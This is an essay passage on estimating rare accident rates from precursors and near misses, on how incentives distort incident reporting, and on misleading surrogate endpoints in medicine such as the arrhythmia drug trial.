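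The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry-run body, objected to adding actual failures to the probabilities of failures that had not happened. Basin and colleagues thought the method acceptable for following trends but not for estimating the absolute accident rate. They also suggested scoring only the first part of the Three Mile Island accident as a precursor and giving the later failures their usual probabilities. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that a score of 1 overcounts the accident, because the relief valve could have closed and the same circumstances would not lead to core damage every time.

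INPO also rescored 48 of the 52 most serious events, and this made far more difference than any statistical correction. Its scores were lower than the original study's in all but one case. The study scored the Browns Ferry fire at 0.39, while INPO put it below 0.004. Much of that gap came from judgements about whether the crew could have restored cooling. For example, the study treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while INPO gave it a probability of 0.05.

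Not counting Three Mile Island, INPO rescored 47 events. The original scores for these add up to about 0.92 expected accidents, and INPO's add up to at most 0.03, about thirty times lower. Basin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to systematic bias in the two groups. They were not neutral either, since they worked for the contractor that had done much of the original study.

The one accident that happened favours the higher scores, because the chance of at least one accident is about 60% when 0.92 are expected and about 3% when 0.03 are expected. But this comparison is biased, because the accident is a large part of why the study began and why its period ended when it did.

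### Borrowing from other plants and firms

The prior can also contain real information, such as the records of similar systems. Suppose the accident rates in a group of systems follow a gamma distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 500$ years, which has a mean of 0.0010 a year. The invented system's record of no accidents in 100 years changes its estimate to $0.5/600 = 0.00083$. The general formula is a weighted average:

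$$\frac{\alpha+n}{\beta+T} = w\,\frac{n}{T} + (1-w)\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad w = \frac{T}{\beta+T}.$$

Here the system's own record has a weight of one sixth. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* uses the same formula with a separate prior for each of six technologies, including nuclear, wind and gas. The prior hardly affects the estimate for an electricity link with 53 recorded trips, but the estimate for a wind farm with no recorded trips depends mostly on it.

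The result depends on how much the systems in the group differ. If they were much more alike ($\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 5{,}000$), with the same mean, the estimate would be 0.00098. If they varied much more ($\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 50$), it would be 0.00033. A hierarchical model estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the records of the whole group and gives them their own prior, called a hyperprior. This works well for common events such as pump failures. With only a few accidents in the whole group, the data provide little information about how much accident rates vary, so the estimates depend heavily on the hyperprior.

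The simplest form of pooling treats every plant as identical. The NRC did this for American reactors, using one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years to estimate a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range of roughly 0.1 to 8 in 10,000. That range matches a posterior with $\alpha + n = 1$, and the Jeffreys prior would have given about 0.5 to 10 in 10,000. The NRC considers such estimates too coarse for regulation, because plants differ in design and operation and have changed a great deal since the accident. Its estimates from plant models range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of about 25 between the safest and most dangerous plants.

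Pooling has an advantage over detailed models of single plants. Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, argue that the record of a whole population automatically includes human errors, recoveries and dependencies between systems that a plant model may miss. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, they proposed that the American offshore regulator adopt the nuclear method.

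But Cooke and colleagues expected offshore platforms to vary more than reactors. The United States had 104 commercial reactors at the time, and their operators all belonged to INPO and shared an insurer, while the Gulf of Mexico had about 3,400 active platforms. The Gulf's records were also less complete. Inspectors found breaches by reading the operators' logs once a year, and the logs may have omitted some cases where someone discovered by accident that a safety device was out of order. Such omissions would make a barrier look more reliable than it is.

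Researchers have since applied hierarchical models to process industries. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrates one on the Deepwater Horizon accident and reports more consistent results with hyperpriors than with an ordinary Bayesian prior. Because the accident had already happened, the example illustrates the method but does not test whether it can forecast.

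*On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* models the counts of near accidents and accidents jointly with a multinomial distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of counts when every event ends in one of several outcomes. This doesn't remove the cancellation in the invented system, though. If no firm in the group has had an accident, the estimated share of events that end in one still comes from the prior.

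### Comparing estimates with later accidents

Sattison reports two estimates of the severe accident rate, 2.3 per thousand reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 and 0.16 per thousand for 1980 and 1981. The American reactor record provides a rough test of both. American reactors ran for roughly another 3,400 reactor-years between the end of 1979 and the NRC's calculation, with no further core damage. Over that period, the first rate implies about eight expected accidents and about a 1 in 2,500 chance of none. The second implies about 0.5 expected accidents and a 58% chance of none.

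The first estimate may still have been right for the 1970s, but Basin and colleagues had warned in 1983 against using it for the future because plants were already correcting the faults that the precursors had revealed. When a precursor programme leads plants to fix faults, forecasts based on its earlier data will be too high. The second estimate passed the test, but any lower estimate would also have passed, since even a rate of zero predicts no accidents.

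Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi). The rate is about 3.3 per ten thousand reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. International guidelines call for at most 1 per ten thousand at old plants and 1 per hundred thousand at new ones. At the limit for old plants, one would expect 1.5 accidents, and the chance of five or more is about 2%. But the three Fukushima accidents had one cause. If they count as one event, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 19%. At the limit for new plants, the chance of even three is about 1 in 2,000, so past reactors almost certainly were not that safe on average.

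Wheatley and colleagues made precursor estimates for four regions. Their American estimate falls by a factor of about a hundred after Three Mile Island, and is now close to the figures from plant models. The estimate for Japan, Korea and India would be similar to those for the United States and western Europe without the events that external hazards caused in Japan, mainly the 2011 Fukushima disaster and a 2007 event at Kashiwazaki. An analyst with only the region's ordinary precursors would have had no sign of its largest risk. The estimates outside the United States are very imprecise because they convert each event's rating on an international severity scale into a probability.

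Comparing precursor estimates with plant models is a limited check because both use similar event trees, so they can agree while leaving out the same accidents. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

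## What distorts near-miss counts when people are judged by them?

The Bayesian formulas take the number of precursors as given. For near misses, that number is usually a count of reports, and a report exists only if somebody decided to write one. If $N$ near misses happen and people report a share $s$ of them, the number of reports is

$$R = N \times s.$$

Suppose a plant has 1,000 near misses one year and 800 the next, and the share reported rises from 10% to 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160. A manager who looks only at the reports sees a 60% increase, even though near misses fell by 20%.

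The share of near misses reported also affects the conversion factor. Serious accidents are hard to hide, so a plant that divides its accidents by its near-miss reports gets $q/s$ instead of $q$. If people report a tenth of near misses, this is ten times the true factor, but it still gives the right accident rate as long as the share stays at a tenth. If the share doubles, the old factor gives twice the true accident rate.

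### Pressure in both directions

When managers treat near misses as failures, employees report a smaller share of them, either leaving events out or putting them in a category that nobody counts. Setting a quota for near-miss reports raises the share, but mostly for events that are easy to find, such as a cable left across a walkway.

Take an invented plant with 50 workers, where 900 trivial and 100 serious near misses happen every year.

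| | Trivial reports | Serious reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bonus for a low count | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Quota of one report per worker per month | 580 | 20 | 600 |

The plant is equally dangerous in all three cases. The quota's one benefit is that it brings in 20 serious reports instead of 10, but somebody has to find them among 600.

Researchers can measure suppression better for injuries than for near misses. An injury leaves traces, such as a medical bill, that they can compare with the employer's records, whereas a near miss often leaves none. People probably report an even smaller share of near misses than of injuries.

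### How many injuries go unrecorded

Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or to the workers' compensation system. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies counted. In one study, 91% of nursing-home workers with low back pain had not filed a compensation claim, while in another, 21% of patient-care workers had not told management about a needle or other sharp injury. Nearly all the studies were one-off surveys that relied on memory, so none of these figures can serve as a general correction factor.

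Workers report a larger share of severe injuries than of minor ones. In one of the reviewed studies, from Michigan, 68% of workers with work-related pain had filed no claim, compared with 45% of those who had lost work time and 27% of those who had missed more than seven days in a row. Some of this underreporting is reasonable, since a worker who lost no pay may have little to claim. But claims captured 32% of all cases and 73% of the long absences, so the ratio of all cases to long absences calculated from claims would be less than half the true ratio. An injury triangle like Heinrich's built from such records will have too narrow a base.

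Comparisons of separate records also find large gaps. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey by Pransky and colleagues in which about 30% of manufacturing workers said they had lost work time or had their duties restricted because of an injury, but only 5% had an injury recorded in the log that federal law requires. Glazner and colleagues studied 433 companies building Denver's airport and found that the injury rate based on compensation claims was twice the published rate for that industry and place.

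A company can also lower its lost-time injury rate by moving injuries into other categories. An employer who gives an injured carpenter desk work avoids recording a day away from work. Welch, Dong and colleagues report that lost-time injury rates at the largest American construction employers fell by as much as 92% between 1988 and 1999. The rate of cases with restricted work rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers between 1990 and 2000. Better treatment may explain part of this, because light duty can be good for a patient. Welch, Dong and colleagues also found that at least 14% of construction employers in Massachusetts had misclassified workers as independent contractors, whose injuries do not go into the injury log.

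The line between a recordable injury and first aid matters even more, because so many cases fall below it. Welch and Hunting's *Injury Surveillance in Construction* reports 256 injuries in the official log of one large construction project and 1,515 that the site classed as first aid or medical treatment only. If one in 20 of the 1,515 belonged in the log, the site's recordable rate would be about 30% higher.

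### Bonuses, discipline and contracts

There is little evidence that bonuses for low injury rates discourage reporting, although they are often blamed for it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that 22% of American manufacturers had such schemes in 2010. About 69% disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour, and 56% tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident. GAO found only two studies of whether reward schemes affect reporting, and neither found a link. But both relied on workers' impressions, and researchers can rarely see the medical records that would reveal unreported injuries. Several experts GAO interviewed thought group rewards carry the greatest risk of underreporting, because the whole team loses its bonus when one worker reports an injury.

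The evidence on discipline is stronger. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices, 85% of those they approached. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 17 of 70 apprentices (24%) said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with about 48% elsewhere (ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.78). Reporting was slightly more common on sites with individual rewards (ratio 1.23, interval 1.04 to 1.46), and rewards for supervisors made no difference.

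Rewards may still do harm. Firms that pay them may also manage safety more carefully in other ways, and an apprentice can't know about an injury that a colleague successfully hid. One apprentice described crews keeping quiet to reach a bonus at 100 days, while another thought prizes made people more careful.

The reasons workers give for not reporting injuries suggest that fear of losing work matters more than bonuses, but that neither is the main reason. Of the 135 construction workers surveyed by Moore and colleagues, 36 had at some point failed to report an injury. Of these, 72% said the injury was small, 25% feared that contractors would not hire them again, and 14% wanted a safety bonus. Only 22% of the workers who received the survey returned it, so the percentages are rough.

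Companies also have several financial reasons to prefer a low count to an accurate one. GAO found that among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates paid bonuses for low rates, against 13% of the others. The intervals are wide (24–55% and 6–23%), and firm size may explain some of the gap, because large manufacturers paid these bonuses more often than small ones (45% against 12.5%) and clients may ask large firms for their rates more often. Insurers use injury rates to set premiums, and OSHA uses them to choose workplaces to inspect. OSHA also exempts some firms from routine inspections if they have good safety systems and relatively low rates.

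### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. GAO notes that an independent panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, meaning control over substances that can burn or explode.

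More honest injury reporting would not have corrected that mistake. The explosion happened after a distillation tower was overfilled during start-up. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 report that most start-ups of the same tower over the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels. These were precursors in the strict sense, and instruments had recorded them, but BP did not investigate them as near misses.

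Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the spill, on 8 March the crew had taken about half an hour to notice fluid flowing into the well. On 20 April they again missed the signs of an inflow. Another Transocean rig had a similar near miss in the North Sea four months before the disaster, after a pressure test seemed to show that the well was sealed. Transocean prepared a warning, but it never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

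Even after the explosion, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its rate of recordable injuries and the potential severity of its incidents, and gave its executives a safety bonus. A single disaster adds few cases to an injury rate that covers thousands of workers.

### When a near miss looks like a success

An accurate count can still mislead if people take each harmless ending as proof that the barriers work. NASA's managers did this with the eroded O-rings before the loss of Challenger, and with foam strikes before the loss of Columbia. In October 2002, foam from the fuel tank hit one of the boosters on Atlantis. Managers chose not to class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would normally have required them to resolve it before the next launch. Two flights later, foam from the same part of the tank fatally damaged Columbia.

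Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this tendency in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of them NASA staff, judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. They all read about the same decisions, but some were told that the mission succeeded, some that it escaped failure by luck, and others that it failed. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who had learned that earlier rovers came through undamaged took more risks, although everyone was given the same probabilities of damage.

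The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became less cautious about hurricanes when a past near miss seemed like a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious when it seemed like one that almost happened. The participants were mostly making hypothetical choices, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a launch decision.

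It is only partly rational to be reassured by a harmless near miss, because it is evidence of danger as well as safety. Suppose engineers expect debris to hit a vehicle once in 10 flights and think 1 strike in 20 would destroy it, which makes the risk 1 in 200 per flight. Debris then hits the vehicle on each of the next 10 flights and does no harm. If the engineers give their initial estimate of strike frequency the weight of 10 flights and their initial estimate of how dangerous a strike is the weight of 20 strikes, Bayesian updating gives 0.55 strikes per flight and a 1 in 30 chance that a strike destroys the vehicle. Each strike now looks less dangerous, but the estimated risk per flight has risen to about 1 in 55.

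People often make the opposite mistake after an accident. Bagian (2004) warns in *The Opportunity of Precursors* that they treat a bad outcome as proof of a bad decision, although managers of large projects hear many last-minute worries and most come to nothing. Someone who reads only disaster reports will overestimate how clearly the near misses stood out.

### Confidentiality and immunity

In American aviation, the agency that collects reports is separate from the one that punishes pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, after the crash of TWA Flight 514, but pilots distrusted a system run by the agency that could fine them. NASA took it over in 1976. It removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Reports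 later rose tenfold without a matching rise in accident rates, which is good evidence that people were willing to use the system.

Bagian describes a similar change at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patient-safety centre he ran. The department promised not to use its safety investigations to punish anyone, and defined the exceptions narrowly as crimes, acts under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and purposefully unsafe acts. Reporting then rose 30-fold, and near misses (he calls them close calls) went from 0.05% of reports to 95%. Bagian says he cannot prove that the definitions caused the rise in reporting, and the department was also making other changes. For example, the share of its in-depth investigations that led to any action rose from less than half to more than 99% under the new system.

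Bagian thinks making reports mandatory would not have worked. He quotes Charles Billings, the founder of the aviation reporting system, as saying that "in the final analysis all reporting is voluntary". On this view, people report an event when they see a benefit, or when others witnessed it and they could be penalized for not reporting it. Nuclear plants meet the second condition because they have resident inspectors and severe penalties, but few hospitals or building sites do.

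### Checking for missing reports

Removing the fear of punishment does not guarantee complete reporting. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (Van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) describes a Dutch chemical plant with about 200 employees and a near-miss system that had run for seven years without punishing anyone. The plant received about two reports a day, but a sample of 50 reports contained very few errors that the reporters had made and corrected themselves.

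Van der Schaaf and Kanse asked one of a plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part and described 33 cases in which they had recovered from their own mistakes. That is 2.2 cases a day from one shift, slightly more than the number of reports of all kinds that the whole plant normally received. The operators would have reported only 3 of the 33. On average, they rated the potential consequences of these cases as serious as those of the events in the official reporting system.

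None of the operators mentioned fear or shame, which surprised managers who had expected both. The operators wrote that they had not reported an event because it held no lessons, was not what the reporting system was for, or had left no consequences once they had fixed it. A stronger promise of immunity would not have brought in these reports, but telling operators that events they had fixed were worth reporting might have.

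The missing reports can distort estimates of how often barriers fail, because an operator who catches a mistake is a barrier that worked. Suppose a plant has 40 reports of mistakes, including 2 that the operator failed to catch. The barrier seems to fail 5% of the time. If people report every uncaught mistake but only a tenth of the caught ones, the true figure is 2 in 382, or about 0.5%. The error cancels in an estimate of the plant's own rate of uncaught mistakes, because the reports understate the total number of mistakes by the same factor. It does not cancel if someone applies the 5% to another plant where people report more of the mistakes they catch.

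When two organisations record events separately, analysts can estimate how many both missed. If the first list has $n_1$ events, the second has $n_2$, and $m$ events appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applies this capture–recapture method to two injury registers with 70,063 and 44,075 cases, of which 31,189 appear in both. The simple formula gives about 99,000 injuries, 16,000 more than the 82,949 on record. Adjusting for sex, age and country of birth lowers the estimate of missing cases to 13,522. The method assumes that the two registers miss injuries independently. If the same careful workers report to both, the overlap is too large and the estimate of missing cases is too low. Underreporting was 22.6% among workers in insecure jobs and 15% among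 those in standard ones, so a firm's recorded injury rate may fall because it starts using more temporary staff.

An easier check is to look for suspiciously low counts. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, recommends investigating departments with too few cases as well as those with too many.

### Automatic recording and severity weighting

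Instruments, like the railway equipment that logs trains passing red signals, also record the awkward events that people leave out, such as the high liquid levels at Texas City. But they capture only what engineers thought to measure, so they would have missed most of the Dutch operators' recoveries. Somebody also has to look at the data, which BP failed to do.

Severity weighting reduces the effect of trivial reports. In the invented plant with the bonus and the quota, suppose that 1 in 10,000 trivial near misses and 1 in 100 serious ones end in an accident. Summing these probabilities over the reported events gives 0.11 expected accidents with no pressure, 0.08 with the bonus and 0.26 with the quota. The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, compared with a 23-fold difference in the raw counts. All three estimates are far below the true figure of 1.09 because weighting does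 not correct for unreported events. If bonuses depend on the weighted score, people also have a reason to call a serious event trivial.

The Department of Veterans Affairs scores each event by its severity and probability, but uses the scores to decide what to investigate in detail, not to estimate a rate. Bagian argues that self-reports can't give the true frequency of anything and that their best use is to reveal hazards. The department once received a single report of an MRI scanner pinning down a patient by his "sandbags", which contained magnetic particles instead of sand. No one had reported such a problem before, so a ranking by frequency would have put it at the bottom. When staff visited hospitals and asked, they found similar problems were quite common.

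## Does lowering a surrogate lower the risk?

With a complete and honest count of precursors, an analyst can forecast how many serious failures to expect if nothing else changes. Even a good forecast does not show whether cutting the precursors would reduce failures, which is what managers usually want to know. At the invented site with hand-tool and high-energy work, better gloves and knives nearly halved minor injuries but barely changed expected deaths.

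Medicine has the best-developed methods for distinguishing surrogates that only forecast an outcome from those worth acting on, because researchers can randomise the intervention and count the deaths. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that replaces the outcome patients care about. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, repeat a slogan from the field: "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Cancer patients whose tumours shrink during treatment live longer than other cancer patients, so shrinkage helps forecast survival. But the patients whose tumours shrank may have been stronger to begin with, in which case a drug that shrinks more tumours need not lengthen anyone's life.

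### Suppressing extra heartbeats

Some people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death. Irregular rhythms also predicted cardiac death independently of how weak the heart was. A causal link was plausible because an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Several drugs suppressed the beats, and according to Fleming and Powers, doctors gave two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, to over a quarter of a million Americans a year.

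Nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives. A pilot study compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, but it was too small to reveal any effect on deaths, according to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. If the five groups were equal, each had about 100 patients. At the death rates observed later, we would expect 3 or 4 deaths in the placebo group and 8 in a drug group, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

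In June 1987, the full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked with a portable heart monitor whether the extra beats subsided. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed them in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only these patients, in whom a drug had already improved the surrogate, entered the comparison. The investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

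The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in 1989, after an average of ten months of follow-up. The final counts are below. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) also reports the totals.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
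| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die, which is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Fainting, non-fatal bouts of rapid heartbeat and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so anyone who had monitored only those milder events would have thought the drugs harmless. The precursor count had stayed level while the conversion factor rose.

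The trial continued with moricizine in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this part also ended early because more patients died or had cardiac arrests on the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress the beats. The beats may still help forecast risk. The harm may also be specific to the patients studied, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to heart conditions the trial had not included.

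### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989, the year the trial stopped the two drugs. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test for "no treatment effect" on the surrogate to be a valid test for "no treatment effect" on the true outcome as well. Researchers usually check four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
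2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome go together.
4. Once one adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the demanding one. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, it requires

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

If a surrogate captures a treatment's full effect on the outcome, a doctor who knows a patient's surrogate value learns nothing more about the patient's prospects from knowing which treatment the patient took. Irregular heartbeats clearly fail this test as a surrogate for death with the drugs encainide and flecainide. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats associated with higher mortality, but mortality rose, so the drugs must have affected deaths by some other route.

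A trial of 1,233 patients with kidney failure shows how a surrogate can meet the first three conditions and still mislead because it fails the fourth. Such patients are often anaemic, and the surrogate was haematocrit, the percentage of the blood made up of red cells. Fleming and Powers report that patients with a higher haematocrit died less often on both the standard and the high dose of the drug Epogen, with a 30% lower risk of death for every additional 10 points. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it caused blood clots.

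Arguing from biology that the fourth condition holds requires knowing every important path by which the disease harms patients and every path by which the drug acts. Fleming and Powers think researchers can rarely know this much.

The statistical check is weak because a surrogate can pass when the trial is too small to detect the remaining effect. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by 26%, and that after adjustment for the surrogate the remaining cut is 10%, with a 95% interval from a 26% cut to a 10% increase. The surrogate passes because the remaining effect is not statistically significant, but the interval is compatible with the surrogate explaining the whole effect or almost none of it. Narrowing the interval enough to tell takes an even larger trial than detecting the effect on deaths, and surrogates are meant to make such trials unnecessary.

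Randomisation doesn't fully protect the check either. Patients' surrogate values arise after treatment starts, so an unmeasured factor such as general frailty can affect both the surrogate and the outcome and distort the adjustment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting standard, calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

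### Comparing effects across trials

The main alternative compares treatment effects across many randomised trials. For each trial, researchers calculate the effect on the surrogate, $\Delta S$, and the effect on the true outcome, $\Delta T$. The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\Delta T$ between trials that $\Delta S$ accounts for. It is 1 if the surrogate effects predict the outcome effects perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict them.

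Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, collect several results from cancer research.

| Surrogate and true outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level $R^2$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No tumour left at surgery, for survival without recurrence (breast cancer) | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0–0.25) |
| Disease-free survival, for overall survival (HER2-positive breast cancer) | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
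| Survival without progression, for overall survival (advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis) | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
| The same, later analysis | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

In the first row, the surrogate predicts individual patients' outcomes very well. Patients with no tumour left at surgery had less than half the rate of later recurrence or death of those with remaining tumour (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet treatments that cleared more tumours were hardly any better at preventing recurrence. Critics objected that the 12 trials compared very different treatments and mixed types of breast cancer. That is a reason to doubt the exact trial-level figure, but Buyse and colleagues are right that the association within patients cannot show whether clearing more tumours prevents more recurrences.

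The colorectal cancer results show that a validated link between a surrogate and an outcome can weaken even when the surrogate itself doesn't change. Progression-free survival was a good surrogate for overall survival when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer after the cancer progressed. As more effective later treatments became available, what happened before progression mattered less for how long patients lived.

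Blood pressure is among the best-supported surrogates. In 2005, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee examined trials with about 500,000 patients, which assessed five classes of drug separately in case their side effects differed. Reductions in blood pressure predicted reductions in strokes very well, heart attacks less well and heart failure poorly. A surrogate can thus be valid for one outcome but a poor predictor of another.

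Even a high $R^2$ leaves some risk that a new treatment does harm. Let $\mu_T$ be the average benefit in past trials and $\sigma_T$ its spread between trials. If both effects follow a joint normal distribution, a new treatment with an average effect on the surrogate does harm with probability

$$P(\Delta T < 0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_T}{\sigma_T\sqrt{1-R^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If past treatments lengthened life by 1 month on average, with a spread of 2 months, and $R^2$ is 0.81, the probability is about 13%. If they lengthened life by 3 months with the same spread, it is only 4%, even with an $R^2$ of 0.25. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, make the same point, and extend the calculation to subgroups of patients who may face a higher risk than the average.

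### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paradox can arise through several causal routes, and VanderWeele (2013) shows in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that it can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

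A treatment can cause harm through a mechanism that doesn't involve the surrogate. Fleming and Powers think this probably explains the excess deaths on encainide and flecainide, although the trial's investigators wrote that the mechanism remained unknown. If suppressing extra heartbeats prevented a third of the deaths seen on placebo, the drugs must have killed about 6 in every 100 patients in some other way.

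A surrogate can also look more important than it is when it shares a cause with the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their babies. A high level of virus in the mother's blood causes both. Fleming and Powers argue that a drug that raised the CD4 count late in pregnancy, without reducing the virus, would not protect the baby. Any side effect would then leave mother and child worse off despite the higher CD4 count.

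The paradox can occur without side effects if a treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and worsens it in others. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a blood marker has no influence on survival for 80. The other 20 survive the year only if their marker is good, which it is in 10 of them. A drug turns the marker good in 60 of the 80 but turns it bad in 5 of the 10 whose survival depended on it, so the marker improves overall while five more patients die.

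| | Good marker | Bad marker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 10, none die | 90, of whom 10 die | 10 |
| With the drug | 65, none die | 35, of whom 15 die | 15 |

With the drug, the share of patients with a good marker rises from 10% to 65%, and patients with a good marker do better whether or not they take the drug. Yet deaths rise by half. If a bad marker is treated as a precursor, the number of precursors falls by 61%, but the conversion factor rises from 11% to 43%.

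*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox: better surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment shifts the surrogate in the good direction across its whole range, and treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones at every surrogate value. The example fails only the third, since 43% of treated patients with a bad marker die, compared with 11% of untreated ones. Checking that condition requires outcomes from patients who received the new treatment, as well as surrogate data.

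Even with outcome data from a trial, researchers cannot observe directly whether the people whose surrogate improved are the people who benefited, because no patient both takes and doesn't take the drug. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, calculate how useful a surrogate would be in the worst case among a range of possibilities that fit the data. When a mismatch between those two groups could be hidden in the data, their method gives the surrogate a weight close to zero. This caution reduces predictive accuracy somewhat. They demonstrated the method with a surrogate very close to the outcome, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a stand-in for the change after two years.

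### A new intervention needs new evidence

A surrogate that is reliable for one class of drug can mislead for another. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and reduce heart disease, which made blood lipids look like a reliable surrogate. Torcetrapib, which works by a different mechanism, raised HDL cholesterol substantially and lowered LDL further when added to a statin, but the trial ended early because more patients taking it died. Fleming and Powers suggest that the drug raised blood pressure through a hormone system unrelated to lipids. They conclude that a surrogate's validity does not carry over to an intervention that differs in the size or duration of its effect, in the other causes of the disease it acts on, or in its side effects.

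In precursor programmes too, each new kind of intervention needs its own evidence that reducing precursors also reduces accidents. Suppose a railway has found that training drivers reduces both the number of trains that pass red signals and the number of collisions. It then installs a warning buzzer in the cab, and even fewer trains pass red signals. Drivers who come to rely on it may be slower to notice danger when the buzzer fails, so collisions might fall much less, or not at all. Training an AI model until a warning sign disappears is also a new kind of intervention, and needs its own evidence that the risk has fallen.

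Collisions are usually too rare to show quickly whether the buzzer prevents them. The railway could instead pool its data with other railways that have fitted the buzzer, and check whether the next barrier fails more often after a red signal than it used to. This would catch some cases where lowering the surrogate doesn't lower the risk. But it could miss others, just as the non-fatal events in the arrhythmia trial gave no sign of the extra deaths.

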